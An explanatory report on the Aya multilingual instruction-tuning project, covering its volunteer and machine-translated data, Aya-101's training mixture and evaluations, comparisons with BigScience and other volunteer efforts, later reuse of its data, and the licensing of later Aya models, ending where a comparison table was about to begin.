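# How the Aya multilingual AI project was received, criticised and used

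## What Aya released, and how it compares with BLOOM and other volunteer projects

Aya is an open-science project to make language models follow instructions in about a hundred languages. It was started and coordinated by Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the non-profit research lab of the Canadian company Cohere. Nearly 3,000 volunteers signed up to write and correct data. In February 2024 the lab released the volunteers' data, along with a far larger collection built from existing datasets and a model called Aya-101. The project's researchers describe it as participatory research, meaning research done with the help of the people it concerns, in this case speakers of the languages.

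### Why instruction data was mostly English

A language model first learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining alone, a model may well answer a question with more questions. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on pairs of a request (the prompt) and a good answer (the completion). Before Aya, most producers of these pairs worked in English. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Aya-101, cites an audit that found 73% of popular instruction datasets were mainly English.

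The effort of producing prompt-and-response pairs explains much of this. Writing them by hand is slow, so the hand-written sets were small. The software company Databricks got 15,000 pairs from its employees. An OpenAI model generated the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca. Other teams took datasets that researchers had built for older tasks, such as sorting reviews into good and bad, and put each entry into a fixed sentence pattern. This templating produces millions of pairs with little effort, but the available datasets were also mostly English.

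Data for other languages was usually translated data, made by running English pairs through a machine translation system. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong. One English prompt asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". NLLB, Meta's No Language Left Behind translation model, translated the choice into the Spanish for "discouraged or tired", which left the question without an answer. The problem is worst for low-resource languages, those with little digital text or labelled data to train on, because there is little existing data to template and the translation systems are weaker.

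The main multilingual effort before Aya was xP3, a set of 81 million templated pairs in 46 languages from the BigScience workshop. English made up 39% of it. Singh and colleagues point out that xP3 gave the instructions in English even when the material was in another language.

### What came out in February 2024

Volunteers built the Aya Dataset by writing new prompt and completion pairs or editing existing ones. It has 204,114 pairs, about 2% of them in English, and covers 65 languages by the paper's count, though some press reports gave 67. The project made the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million pairs in 114 languages, by templating 44 existing datasets and translating 19. The lab also published a set of test prompts, the Aya Evaluation Suite, and the code for the website the volunteers used. It released all the data under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use.

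Singh and colleagues count 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. Üstün and colleagues give the same number of users but 110 countries, and neither paper explains the difference. Users signed up for 134 languages, including dialects, but only 65 languages had enough contributions to be included in the Dataset. India had the most users, 346, while Bulgaria, Kuwait and a few other countries had one each. Many annotators contributed a pair or two and left.

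Aya-101 has 13 billion parameters and open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, whatever the licence then allows them to do (here it is Apache 2.0 again). The lab did not pretrain it. It took mT5, an existing Google model that already covered 101 languages, and tuned it on about 203 million examples. The make-up of that mixture matters for everything people later said about the project:

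| Source of training examples | Examples | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| xP3x, a pruned extension of BigScience's xP3 | 168 million | 101 |
| Aya Collection, templated part | 18.9 million | 61 |
| Aya Collection, translated part | 7.5 million | 93 |
| Synthetic data, translated | 6.8 million | 93 |
| Other public datasets with permissive licences | 1.65 million | 14 |
| Aya Dataset (volunteers) | 199,500 | 64 |

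The volunteers' pairs make up about a tenth of one percent of the examples by count. This somewhat understates their weight, since the developers experimented with drawing on some sources more heavily than others. The volunteers' work also focused more on lower-resourced languages, which made up 56% of it, compared with 14% of xP3x. Even so, the 3,000 volunteers supplied only a small part of Aya-101's training data.

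Several later models also use the Aya name. Aya 23 covers 23 languages, Aya Expanse is its successor, Aya Vision takes images as well as text, and Tiny Aya is a family of small models. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse derive from Command, Cohere's own line of models, rather than from Aya-101, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with the developers of 14 open model projects.

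Other researchers liked the first release. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the paper on the model, by Üstün and colleagues, a Best Paper Award in Bangkok in August 2024, according to its online archive. The ACL's annual meeting is one of the field's main conferences. Cohere For AI's *C4AI Newsletter September 2024* (2024) congratulated "all the authors and Aya collaborators worldwide", but the prize did not cover the separate paper on the volunteers' dataset.

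### Aya and BigScience

BigScience, a volunteer workshop, is the natural comparison for Aya. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, coordinated it from 2021 to 2022. Its main product was BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Two papers by participants describe the project. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) covers the model, and *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) covers how the collaboration worked.

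| | Aya | BigScience |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Cohere For AI | Hugging Face, with a French public grant of supercomputer time |
| Who took part | 2,997 registered users, 119 countries | over 1,200 registered, 365 with a traceable contribution, 38 countries |
| What volunteers did | mostly wrote, edited and rated prompts and answers | joined 30 working groups, on everything from data to law |
| Model | 13 billion parameters, tuned from mT5 | 176 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch |
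| Languages | 101 in the model, 65 in the volunteers' data | 46, plus 13 programming languages |
| Pay for volunteers | none; thank-you gifts | none |
| Credit | leaderboard; 33 authors on the dataset paper | hundreds of names on the BLOOM paper, sorted by task |
| Licence of the model | Apache 2.0 | Responsible AI License, which puts conditions on use |

Comparing the number of countries slightly favours Aya, because its 119 include every place where somebody registered, whereas the 38 for BigScience include only people whose contribution Akiki and colleagues could trace. Linåker and colleagues, using a looser count, put BigScience at 66. The projects also asked volunteers to do different things. A BigScience volunteer might design a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units for the model) or study the law on AI in another country, while an Aya volunteer needed only fluency in a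 language and a browser, and 46% of Aya's users connected by phone. Aya's much lower requirements were deliberate. Singh and colleagues argue that command of a language is itself a form of expertise, which academic science tends to exclude.

BigScience and Aya used their volunteers differently because they were building different things. Pretraining a model of BLOOM's size takes specialists and a supercomputer, and the French state gave BigScience computing time on its Jean Zay machine. BigScience's organisers wanted outsiders to have a say in choices that companies usually make alone, and they opposed what Akiki and colleagues call the "train first, ask questions later" approach. They wrote an ethical charter early on to guide the working groups. Aya relied on Google for pretraining and had its volunteers work on the data.

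Aya also drew heavily on BigScience's work. More than four-fifths of Aya-101's fine-tuning examples come from an extension of BigScience's instruction data. Niklas Muennighoff, whom the BLOOM paper lists among its major contributors, is an author of both Aya papers. Aya therefore looks more like a continuation of BigScience than a rival, focused on the part of the work that BigScience had put the least effort into.

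The best outside evidence on governance is a study by Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers, including one from Cohere's lab and one from BigScience. Its limits are that they interviewed people who ran projects, not the volunteers in them, and that one of the four authors works at Hugging Face. The BigScience they describe was more centralised than its reputation suggests. Working groups debated and sought consensus, but between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time, only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. An interviewee from EleutherAI, another volunteer collective, said, "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus". Akiki and colleagues partly concede this. They report that Hugging Face contributed its own resources when a deadline was near and there was still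 no consensus, and they doubt that the project would have managed without them.

Cohere's interviewee described a simpler arrangement, in which the lab started the project and provided structure, pace and deadlines, while contributors decided how much to do and whether to lead. Those who led the work on one language were called Language Ambassadors. Staff often held the same meeting in four time zones. They ran the project on Discord, a chat service, but many language leads preferred something else, such as WhatsApp. The interviewee called such projects "clearly built by the community for the community".

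Volunteers could change what the data contained, but the choice of mT5 as the base model had already determined which languages Aya-101 would learn. The lab had given priority to mT5's 101 languages, which did not include Wolof, a West African language. Volunteers contributed so much Wolof that the project added it to the Dataset, but Üstün and colleagues had to drop it when they trained Aya-101.

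### Aya-101 against BLOOMZ and mT0

The developers tested Aya-101 against BLOOMZ and mT0, which BigScience researchers had made by tuning BLOOM and mT5, respectively, on the xP3 dataset. Üstün and colleagues report that Aya-101 beat both on most tasks while covering twice as many languages.

That comparison is lopsided because xP3 covers only 46 languages and the tests covered 99. For a fairer comparison, Üstün and colleagues also tested Aya-101 against mT0x, a version of mT0 tuned on xP3x for the same 101 languages. The two models share a base model and a set of languages, so they differ mainly in their instruction data. The researchers also left some kinds of task out of the training mixture, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, to see whether the tuning carried over to tasks the model had not been trained on.

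Aya-101 scored 13.1% higher on discriminative tasks, where the model picks among given answers, and 11.7% higher on generative tasks, where it writes its own. These are relative gains, so a 13.1% gain would raise a score of 50 points to about 56.6. Human judges also compared answers from the two models in seven languages, and Aya-101 had a win rate of 75%.

The developers produced these results themselves in early 2024, on models that are now long outdated. The human test is the most persuasive because people judged whole answers, but it covered only seven of the 101 languages and gives little evidence about the low-resource languages the project was meant to serve. The volunteers' work can't explain the whole margin. Aya-101 was also trained on millions of translated and synthetic examples that mT0x lacked. Many of these had longer answers than the academic datasets in xP3x, and judges tend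 to prefer longer answers.

### OpenAssistant and Masakhane

OpenAssistant's method is the closest to Aya's. Its volunteers also wrote both prompts and answers, and there were more of them. Singh and colleagues cite over 13,500 annotators and over 10,000 dialogues. But OpenAssistant wasn't designed to be multilingual, and 42.8% of its data is in English. Open calls on the internet seem to attract mostly contributions in languages that already have plenty of data. Aya kept its English share to 2% by recruiting for each language separately and showing separate scores, so that Telugu speakers, for example, could see how Telugu was doing. Aya-101's training mixture includes a cleaned version of the OpenAssistant data.

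Masakhane differs from Aya in its ownership. It is a collective of researchers and speakers who build datasets and models for African languages, with no model company behind it. Its interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that outsiders had collected many African datasets, which African universities then could not afford to access. Masakhane's members decided to make their own. They also teach newcomers to program, train models and write papers, and several of these newcomers have gone on to graduate study abroad. Aya has a much wider reach, but its volunteers joined a plan that a lab in another country had already drawn up. Masakhane has since worked with Cohere's lab on a multilingual test set.

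### Unpaid work for a company's lab

Cohere, which sells language models, has a non-profit lab that asked thousands of people, many of them in poor countries, to produce training data without pay. Linåker and colleagues seem unsure how much the lab's non-profit status matters, since they class Aya as a "non-profit-sponsored" project in one chapter and as a company-sponsored one in another. A company can also gain from such a project without selling the data. People whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed at other organisations gave reputation, recruitment and know-how as reasons to work in the open, and Hugging Face's products improved because of what its staff learned from BigScience.

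The general worry is "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's input for aims it has already fixed and calls the result participation. Abeba Birhane and colleagues discuss it in *Power to the People?* (2022), which Singh and colleagues cite when they present Aya as participatory research. Akiki and colleagues warn of "helicopter research", in which a few institutions develop resources for other people's languages and keep the direction and ownership to themselves. Masakhane's interviewee wants projects to avoid "extractive relationships", pay contributors fairly and ask them what recognition they would like. None of these criticisms is directed at Aya by name. Both papers came out in 2022, before Aya existed, and the interviewee was speaking of contributors in general.

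Aya's defenders point first to the contributors' motives. Singh and colleagues write that contributors acted on "ideals of community, identity, and social justice", and they give examples. The ambassador for Malagasy planned events to build voice apps for people who cannot read. The Telugu volunteers added as many poems as they could find in a traditional form that children learn at school and that chatbots barely cover. Several people wrote with their grandparents. Cohere's interviewee adds that speakers of neglected languages were the easiest to recruit, because they had experienced models that did not support their language.

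Aya recognised contributors with authorship, leaderboard points and gifts. The dataset paper has 33 authors, of whom 23 list the volunteer community or an outside institution as their affiliation, not Cohere or its lab. Contributors earned two leaderboard points for a new prompt-and-answer pair and up to three for rating and editing an existing one. The organisers gave gifts to the most committed volunteers but could not send any to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping to Palestine was estimated at 294 US dollars per T-shirt.

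BigScience did not pay its contributors either. It had no legal entity to pay them through, so every effort depended on people's own motivation and spare time, according to Akiki and colleagues. Organisers told Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, that volunteers joined to gain skills and to work on problems they could not work on in their jobs. A closing survey of BigScience participants suggests similar motives. Nearly 70% said they would join a follow-up, but only 24 people responded, and respondents also asked for more funding.

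It is hard to argue that Aya simply exploited its volunteers. Anyone can use the data they produced, including their own communities, and Cohere has no more right to it than a rival does. But nearly all of the defence of Aya comes from the people who ran the project, which weakens it. Volunteers could have been glad to help even if the terms were unfair, and no independent survey of them is on record.

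Unpaid work also favours people who can afford to do it. Singh and colleagues suggest the time required as one possible reason why some regions contributed so much more than others. Asia supplied 58.8% of contributions and Africa 27.4%, which left under 14% for Europe, Latin America and everywhere else. Poverty is unlikely to explain Europe's small share, so money can't be the only reason. Pay would not have helped at all with some languages, such as Burmese, whose group began with 35 keen volunteers and stopped when civil war reached them.

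## What audits and experiments show about the quality of Aya's data

The main criticism of Aya's data starts from the fact that volunteers wrote or edited only 204,114 of the Aya Collection's 513 million pairs, or about 0.04%. In *Aya*, a short blog post from release day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) correctly concluded from the larger figure and the words "templating and translating" that software had probably generated most of the data, which the project had never hidden.

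But that ratio is a poor guide to what Aya-101 was trained on. Üstün and colleagues trained the model on 25 million examples from their pool of 203 million, and they chose each source's share. In the final model, the volunteers' pairs got 10%, so each was used about 12 times. xP3x makes up over four-fifths of the pool but got only 15%. Translated datasets got 47.5% and translated synthetic data 22.5%. Because 70% of the training examples came from machine-translated sources, the quality of those translations matters more than the 0.04%.

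### Templated pairs

To make templated data, someone takes an existing dataset, such as news articles labelled by topic, and writes a template, such as "What is this article about?" followed by a gap for the text. A program then puts each article into the gap and uses its label as the answer. Aya's volunteers wrote templates in 74 languages.

The trouble with templated data is that thousands of pairs share the same wording, and the answers are often as short as the labels. Models trained on it learn to give short answers. On one set of test prompts, mT0, which BigScience researchers had tuned on templated data, wrote an average of 49 characters per answer, while Aya-101 wrote 310.

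The Aya team knew about this and tried to limit it. Singh and colleagues left out datasets likely to produce one-word answers. For xP3x, at least two reviewers read every template and marked it for removal if its answers were nearly empty, it slightly reworded another template, or it had grammatical errors. They removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones, a large share for data that researchers were already using. This reduced the number of pairs by less than a fifth.

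Templating also requires an existing dataset. High-resource languages account for 85.3% of the templated Aya examples used in training, and low-resource languages for only 5.2%. Low-resource languages make up 50.9% of the translated data.

### Translated pairs

For the translated data, the team picked 19 English datasets and translated them with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, which works one sentence at a time. The output in each language became a new set of pairs.

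Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, used the same version of NLLB to translate test data and listed its typical errors. It tended to skip sentences when given a whole paragraph, so they had to enter one sentence at a time. It also tended to add content to short fragments, such as names, dates and places, and mixed languages unpredictably, for example by sometimes leaving a name in English. They found question-answering data especially hard to translate because the answers are often short fragments. Nine of Aya's 19 translated datasets are for question answering. Choenni and colleagues did not inspect Aya's data, but it very likely contains these errors too.

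A correct translation can also read badly, because machine translations tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source, an effect researchers call translationese. The subject matter also still comes from the English source. Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the American software company Databricks, includes a question about why NFL football is called football when the players mainly use their hands. The Aya team kept that question out of its test set because it depends on American culture, but it translated Dolly in full for the Collection, so the Khmer version, for example, still covers the topics that Databricks employees chose.

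### The project's own checks

Singh and colleagues used ChrF++ to judge the quality of NLLB's translations. It gives a machine translation a score of up to 100 based on how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a human translation of the same sentence. For translations out of English, the mean score was 48.17, with a low of 10.9 and a high of 69.6. They wrote that they interpreted these scores "optimistically" as good enough.

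This is weak evidence about Aya's data, because NLLB's developers had measured the scores on FLORES, a standard translation test, and nobody computed them on Aya's own pairs. The translations are also worst in the languages that depend on them most, which the mean doesn't show. Choenni and colleagues ran NLLB on 100 FLORES sentences per language and grouped the languages by how much of their text was in the pretraining data of XLM-R, another multilingual model. The average score was 52.5 for the languages with the most text, 46.1 for those with little and 40.3 for those with none.

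The team checked some of the output and dropped Standard Arabic written in Latin script and Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, written in Arabic script, because both had so many errors. Little was lost, since neither language is normally written that way. In their safety work, Üstün and colleagues were less optimistic about NLLB, calling its quality "questionable" for some languages. They would not use its output to test the model in those languages, but they still trained on it.

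The project also asked volunteers to give pairs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A dataset's approval ratio is the share of its votes that were thumbs up. The volunteers' original pairs scored about 0.81. xP3 scored the lowest of the groups, at about 0.50, and all the translated datasets scored above 0.50.

These votes have clear limits. Singh and colleagues included any dataset with at least 20 votes, and with only 20, a dataset that half of all raters would approve could easily score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. The raters came from the same community that wrote the top-scoring pairs. They also tended to approve longer texts (the correlation was 0.27), and the project had been urging them to turn short answers into full sentences, so some of the votes probably reflect the project's preferred style. The gap between 0.81 and 0.50 is wide enough that volunteers very likely did prefer their own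 pairs to xP3, but the votes don't show whether speakers outside the project would agree.

### How human the volunteers' pairs are

Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the 204,114 pairs from scratch. The other 65,270 are edits:

| What the volunteers edited | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Other volunteers' original pairs | 43,641 |
| Templated data | 11,013 |
| Translated data | 7,757 |
| xP3 | 2,859 |

About a tenth of the "human" dataset began as templated, translated or xP3 data. An edit counted if it changed at least five characters. The project also kept every original pair, so the dataset can contain both the original and edited versions, and the number of distinct pairs is lower than 204,114. Many edits were substantial, though, and on average they made answers 25% longer.

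The bigger problem is that very few people wrote the data for some languages. The median language had 15 annotators, but 12 languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each. The Zulu data therefore reflects a single person's interests and mistakes. The amount of data also varies widely, from 14,597 pairs in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Malagasy, Tamil, Nepali and Hindi were among the languages where annotators shared the work most evenly.

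Fluency also varied. Üstün and colleagues describe the pairs as the work of native speakers, but Singh and colleagues report that 95 of the 130 people who contributed in English were writing in a second language. Some contributors misunderstood the task. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic by pasting a passage as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, without an instruction. Volunteers reviewed each other's work, but Singh and colleagues say there is no guarantee that every entry was checked.

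Some volunteers used machine translation themselves. A software engineer at Amazon Web Services, who became the project's ambassador for Punjabi, describes doing so in *A Human-Powered Approach to Punjabi Language Preservation in AI*. Recruiting had gone badly. The engineer took posters to Sikh temples and community centres and talked to hundreds of people, but few signed up. The engineer and the friends who helped had not used Punjabi regularly for some time, least of all in writing, and they struggled to type it. With time running out, the engineer built a semi-automatic process:

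1. Google's translation service turned Punjabi news articles into English.
2. A program generated English questions about each article.
3. A person corrected, rewrote or added questions.
4. A question-answering model suggested answers, which a person checked against the article.
5. Google's service translated the result into Punjabi, and a person fixed the errors, especially in the vowel signs.

The engineer estimates that this method was ten times faster than writing by hand, and finished among the project's top ten contributors worldwide. People checked every pair, so the result is much better than raw machine translation. But a translation system produced the Punjabi wording, which the volunteers' data was meant to avoid. This is one contributor's account, so it doesn't show how many others worked this way.

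The engineer was "truly disappointed" by the first model's Punjabi and blamed the narrow focus on news articles. That may be too self-critical. The volunteers' pairs in all 64 languages made up a tenth of the training, so the Punjabi pairs can't have had much influence either way.

### What happened when the developers changed the mixture

Üstün and colleagues trained three versions of Aya-101 that differed only in how much of their training data came from each source. The last four rows of the table show how the model's output scored against reference answers. Higher is better in every row.

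| | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' pairs | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Templated and other public data | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Translated data | 45% | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy on unseen task types | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Translating into English | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translating from English | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Summarising | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
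| Answering questions about a text | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

More templates improved results on the kinds of task that the templates came from. More translated data improved translation into English but barely changed translation from English, where the model has to write in the other language.

For open-ended requests, the developers had GPT-4 compare answers in five languages. It chose the translation-heavy model's answers 47% of the time and the template-heavy model's 31%, so they released the translation-heavy version. They attribute this result to their choice of datasets to translate, which had longer and freer answers. The result supports using translated conversation over templated exercises, but it doesn't show that translated text is as good as text by native speakers.

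Üstün and colleagues write that the human-heavy version commonly did worst, and they attribute this to the small size of the volunteers' dataset. Those pairs made up 25% of the training, so the model was trained on each one more than 30 times and may have started to memorise them. But the averages in the table don't really show this version doing worst, since in every row it is level with or slightly ahead of one of the other two. It was also hardly "human-heavy", since nearly half of its training data was translated. The developers left it out of the comparison on open-ended requests, where the volunteers' writing should have helped most. But in a separate experiment, they added the sources one at a time, and answers to open-ended requests improved at each step, including the last, when the volunteers' pairs were added.

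Professional annotators mostly preferred Aya-101 to the older mT0 models, but they had many complaints. The Russian and Serbian answers had frequent grammatical mistakes. One Arabic answer had odd sentence structure and sounded like a literal translation from English. For one Russian prompt, the annotators preferred a shorter mT0x answer because it was less garbled.

In Spanish numbered lists, Aya-101 put a stray phrase after each number, such as "El trabajo" (work) after the first and "El tiempo" (time) after the second. French lists had different stray phrases, including "Le gouvernement". Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors in the training data caused many of these faults, because the faults were so consistent within each language. The errors that Choenni and colleagues describe would fit this explanation. If the software cut "1." off as a separate sentence, NLLB would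 have received the kind of fragment that makes it add made-up content. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without the translated data. GPT-4, as a judge, did not seem to penalise the strange lists, which is a reason to be careful with its 47% to 31% verdict too.

### Whether machine-translated tests can replace human ones

Among researchers outside the project, Choenni and colleagues come closest to defending NLLB. They took four tests that already existed in professional translations, translated the English versions with NLLB, and compared how models, including Aya-101, did on the two sets of translations. Accuracy differed by only 2.6% on average, and they concluded that machine translation is an acceptable substitute when no human translation exists. That let them extend the tests to as many as 198 languages. They found that models tended to score higher on the low-resource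 languages in the usual tests than on the wider set. On a test of cause and effect, BLOOMZ fell from 63.0% on the usual languages to 54.3% on the wider set, while Aya-101 fell from 82.8% to 79.8%. On two other tests, Aya-101 did slightly better on the wider set.

Some gaps are larger than the average. On a test where the model reads a short story and picks the right ending, Aya-101 lost an average of 4.7 points across ten languages when NLLB did the translation, and 8 points in Basque, Burmese and Russian. A translation system has more chances to make mistakes in longer texts.

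This does not establish the quality of Aya's training data. In all four tests, the model chooses between given answers, and Choenni and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for harder tasks. A model can pick the right ending from a clumsy translation if the gist is intact, but training on clumsy translations teaches it to write clumsily.

### A rival method, and the case for translation

Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, tried to avoid translationese by starting with text that somebody wrote in the target language, such as a Persian Wikipedia passage on Michel Foucault's idea of heterotopia. They translated the passage into English, used a language model to generate a request that it could answer, and translated that request into Persian. The request is still machine-translated, but the answer, which a model trained on the data learns to write, is original Persian.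 They made more than 2.2 million request-answer pairs in 200 languages, mostly this way and without any annotators.

The method has its own faults. Native speakers of 13 languages checked 30 pairs each. They rated how well the answers matched the requests at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but at only 2.9 in Korean. Text taken from web pages included headers and footers. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, about half the requests did not read as requests.

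Köksal and colleagues tuned mT5, the base of Aya-101, on their data and compared the results on a multiple-choice exam in 31 languages. Their model got 36.0% right, very close to Aya-101's 37.3% and above mT0's 31.5%. Aya-101 trained on 25 million examples, while their model trained on a subset of 2.2 million, repeated five times. They did not compare the two models on open-ended writing, where original answers ought to matter most. Their study isn't fully independent of Aya, since Ahmet Üstün, the first author of the Aya-101 paper, is a co-author.

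The same study has the best test of the main argument for translated data, which is that many languages would otherwise have nothing. This is a serious argument. For 37 of Aya-101's 101 languages, the training data contained no volunteers' pairs at all. Köksal and colleagues chose ten languages for which Aya has only translations, among them Welsh, Lao, Khmer and Kazakh, and tuned a separate copy of mT5 for each. In a test where the model sorts short texts into six categories, so that guessing would score 16.7%, they got these averages:

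| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| mT5 without tuning | 19.7% |
| Tuned on Aya's translated data | 35.1% |
| Tuned on Aya's data and MURI's | 37.2% |

Aya's translations therefore about doubled mT5's score, which had been little better than guessing. Adding MURI's pairs raised the score slightly further in every language except Slovenian, though some of that gain may come simply from having more data.

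The models did poorly at writing, however. Köksal and colleagues had each model answer open-ended requests, translated the answers into English, and used another language model to compare them with human answers. The models tuned on Aya's translations won 3.4% of the time, and those with MURI's pairs added won 3.8%. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because their answers had gone through Google Translate and the human ones were in English from the start. Still, a win rate that low means that translated data had not produced a usable assistant in Welsh or Lao. Köksal and colleagues suspect that mT5 was the main obstacle. It was already an old model in 2024, and the small gain from MURI's original texts suggests that better data alone would not have solved the problem.

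## Who has reused Aya's data and models

Anyone, including companies, can train on Aya's data for free and without reporting it. The best evidence of reuse therefore comes from developers who list the datasets they trained on. Companies that sell closed models rarely do this, so some reuse probably goes unnoticed.

### Models trained on Aya's data

The best-known user is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit lab. Its Tülu 3 is an open recipe, with published data, for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's researchers started with 202,285 Aya prompts and used 100,000 of them for instruction tuning. The starting number is close to the size of the Aya Dataset and far smaller than the Collection, so they evidently used the Dataset, which was made by humans. They used another 32,210 Aya prompts in preference training, where a model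 learns from better and worse answers to the same prompt and the volunteers' own answers aren't needed.

The full Tülu 3 tuning mix has 939,344 examples, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of such mixes. Aya makes up just over a tenth of it and is the only source listed as multilingual.

Ai2 later used the Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2, its own family of open models, so the volunteers' pairs very likely went into those too. Other teams pick up Aya's data when they reuse Tülu's. For example, Nile-Chat, a family of models for Egyptian Arabic, was trained on a blend of Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 data, and *Nile-Chat* (2025) lists the Aya Dataset as part of that blend.

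The developers of Lucie-7B, a French open model, used only the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish parts of the Aya Dataset. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) classes the dataset as non-synthetic, meaning that people rather than a large language model created the basic content. The developers seem to have chosen it for that reason, since none of these five languages is short of instruction data.

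The human-made Aya Dataset is often too small to use alone for smaller languages. *BYOL* (2026) describes models for Chichewa, spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, and Māori. The dataset has only 688 pairs in Chichewa, so the developers machine-translated volunteers' pairs from five high-resource languages, which gave 10,884 pairs in Chichewa and 10,196 in Māori.

*Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) did use the large automatic set. The team built a collection of 502,818 pairs in five European languages and tuned nine models on it. They then tuned the same nine on a mix of 1.6 million pairs, which added 928,000 pairs from the Aya Collection, along with some smaller datasets. The smaller mix did better on four of the nine models and came within a point on two others. The team concludes that quality matters more than volume, which is a bit strong given that the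 larger mix did better on five of the nine. Still, tripling the data, mostly with Aya pairs, achieved little. The experiment can't separate Aya's effect from that of the other additions, and it covered only languages that already have plenty of data. The researchers also criticise Aya for having little data per language and for uneven quality in its automatic parts.

Most of these developers chose the small human-made set, and the one team that used the Collection took less than 0.2% of it. This supports the view that the volunteers' pairs are more valuable. Another, simpler reason for the choice is that a developer in 2026 can produce new translations with much better software than the NLLB model Aya used, so the Collection has become outdated faster than text that people wrote.

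### Download counts

Hugging Face shows how many downloads each model had in the previous month. These counts come from Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* and its pages *aya expanse 32b* and *Tiny Aya*:

| Model | Downloads in the previous month | Date read |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 5,441 | 25 June 2026 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 12,074 | 24 August 2026 |
| Tiny Aya Global | about 5,900 | 27 August 2026 |
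| Tiny Aya, all nine versions together | about 13,600 | 27 August 2026 |

These download counts are weak evidence of use. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds about thirty downloads a month, while a university that downloads it once and serves thousands of students adds one. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The site has nearly two million models, and most get almost no downloads. A few thousand a month is therefore well above the norm, but it doesn't show wide adoption.

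They also cite research describing users as "nomadic", because they crowd around a new model and soon move to the next. Aya-101 doesn't quite fit this pattern, since more than two years after its release it had nearly as many monthly downloads as Tiny Aya Global had after six months. Many of those downloads could come from researchers who need an old model as a baseline.

The number of derivatives, models that other people have made by further training, is no better as a measure. *Model Card for tiny-aya-global-SFT*, by a Hugging Face user called emihf, describes a version of Tiny Aya Global tuned to call software tools. The card has a sample question about a time machine and a list of software versions, but no test results. A count of derivatives would give this model the same weight as a carefully tested medical assistant. Aya Expanse 32B also had 87 Spaces, small apps hosted on Hugging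 Face, but these can be anything from working services to abandoned demos.

### From Apache 2.0 to non-commercial licences

In 2024, Üstün and colleagues promised to release Aya's resources under "fully permissive, open-source compliant licenses". Aya-101 and the data have such licences. Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya have a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-NC, which lets people share and adapt the models for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Users must also follow Cohere's acceptable use policy.

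To download Tiny Aya's base model, users give their name, affiliation and country and tick a box agreeing to non-commercial use only. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* directs commercial users to Cohere's sales team. Academic research and free classroom use are allowed, but a start-up that wanted to sell a Yoruba tutoring app built on Tiny Aya would need an agreement with Cohere, even if its founders had written Yoruba prompts and answers for the Aya Dataset. The start-up could still train another model on that dataset, whose licence has not changed.

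The change probably happened because Cohere owned the later base models. Google had already given away the base model of Aya-101, but Aya Expanse builds on Cohere's commercial Command models, and Cohere pretrained Tiny Aya itself.

Critics of loosely used "open" labels would not accept the newer models as open source, because their licences ban commercial use. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition requires open-source licences, which cannot include such a ban, for a model's weights and code, plus the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Critics call the marketing of restricted models as open source "openwashing", a practice that Linåker and colleagues discuss without accusing Aya of it. That charge would be hard to support against Tiny Aya, because Cohere's model cards accurately call it an "open weights research release". A fairer complaint is that the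 project began with a promise of permissive licences, which its newer models don't have.

### Tiny Aya

Cohere released Tiny Aya in February 2026. It has 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter of Aya-101's size, and covers 70 languages, including Wolof, which the developers had to leave out of Aya-101. The family has a pretrained base model, a general assistant called Global, and three regional versions: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The future of multilingual AI "will not be one giant model", according to the launch announcement, as quoted in BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*.

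The method is a long way from the volunteer project of 2024. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe how they produced much of the tuning data with other language models:

1. A translation model put existing prompts into each language, and for some of them another model removed signs of translation or swapped in local references.
2. Three large models each answered the prompt.
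3. One of those three, Cohere's Command A, combined the best parts into a single answer.

The developers then tuned separate models on different groups of languages. They merged each regional model with the general one by combining their parameters, without further training. This kept the regional gains while protecting general instruction-following and safety.

Salamanca and colleagues compared Global with rivals of similar size, including Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya. Higher is better:

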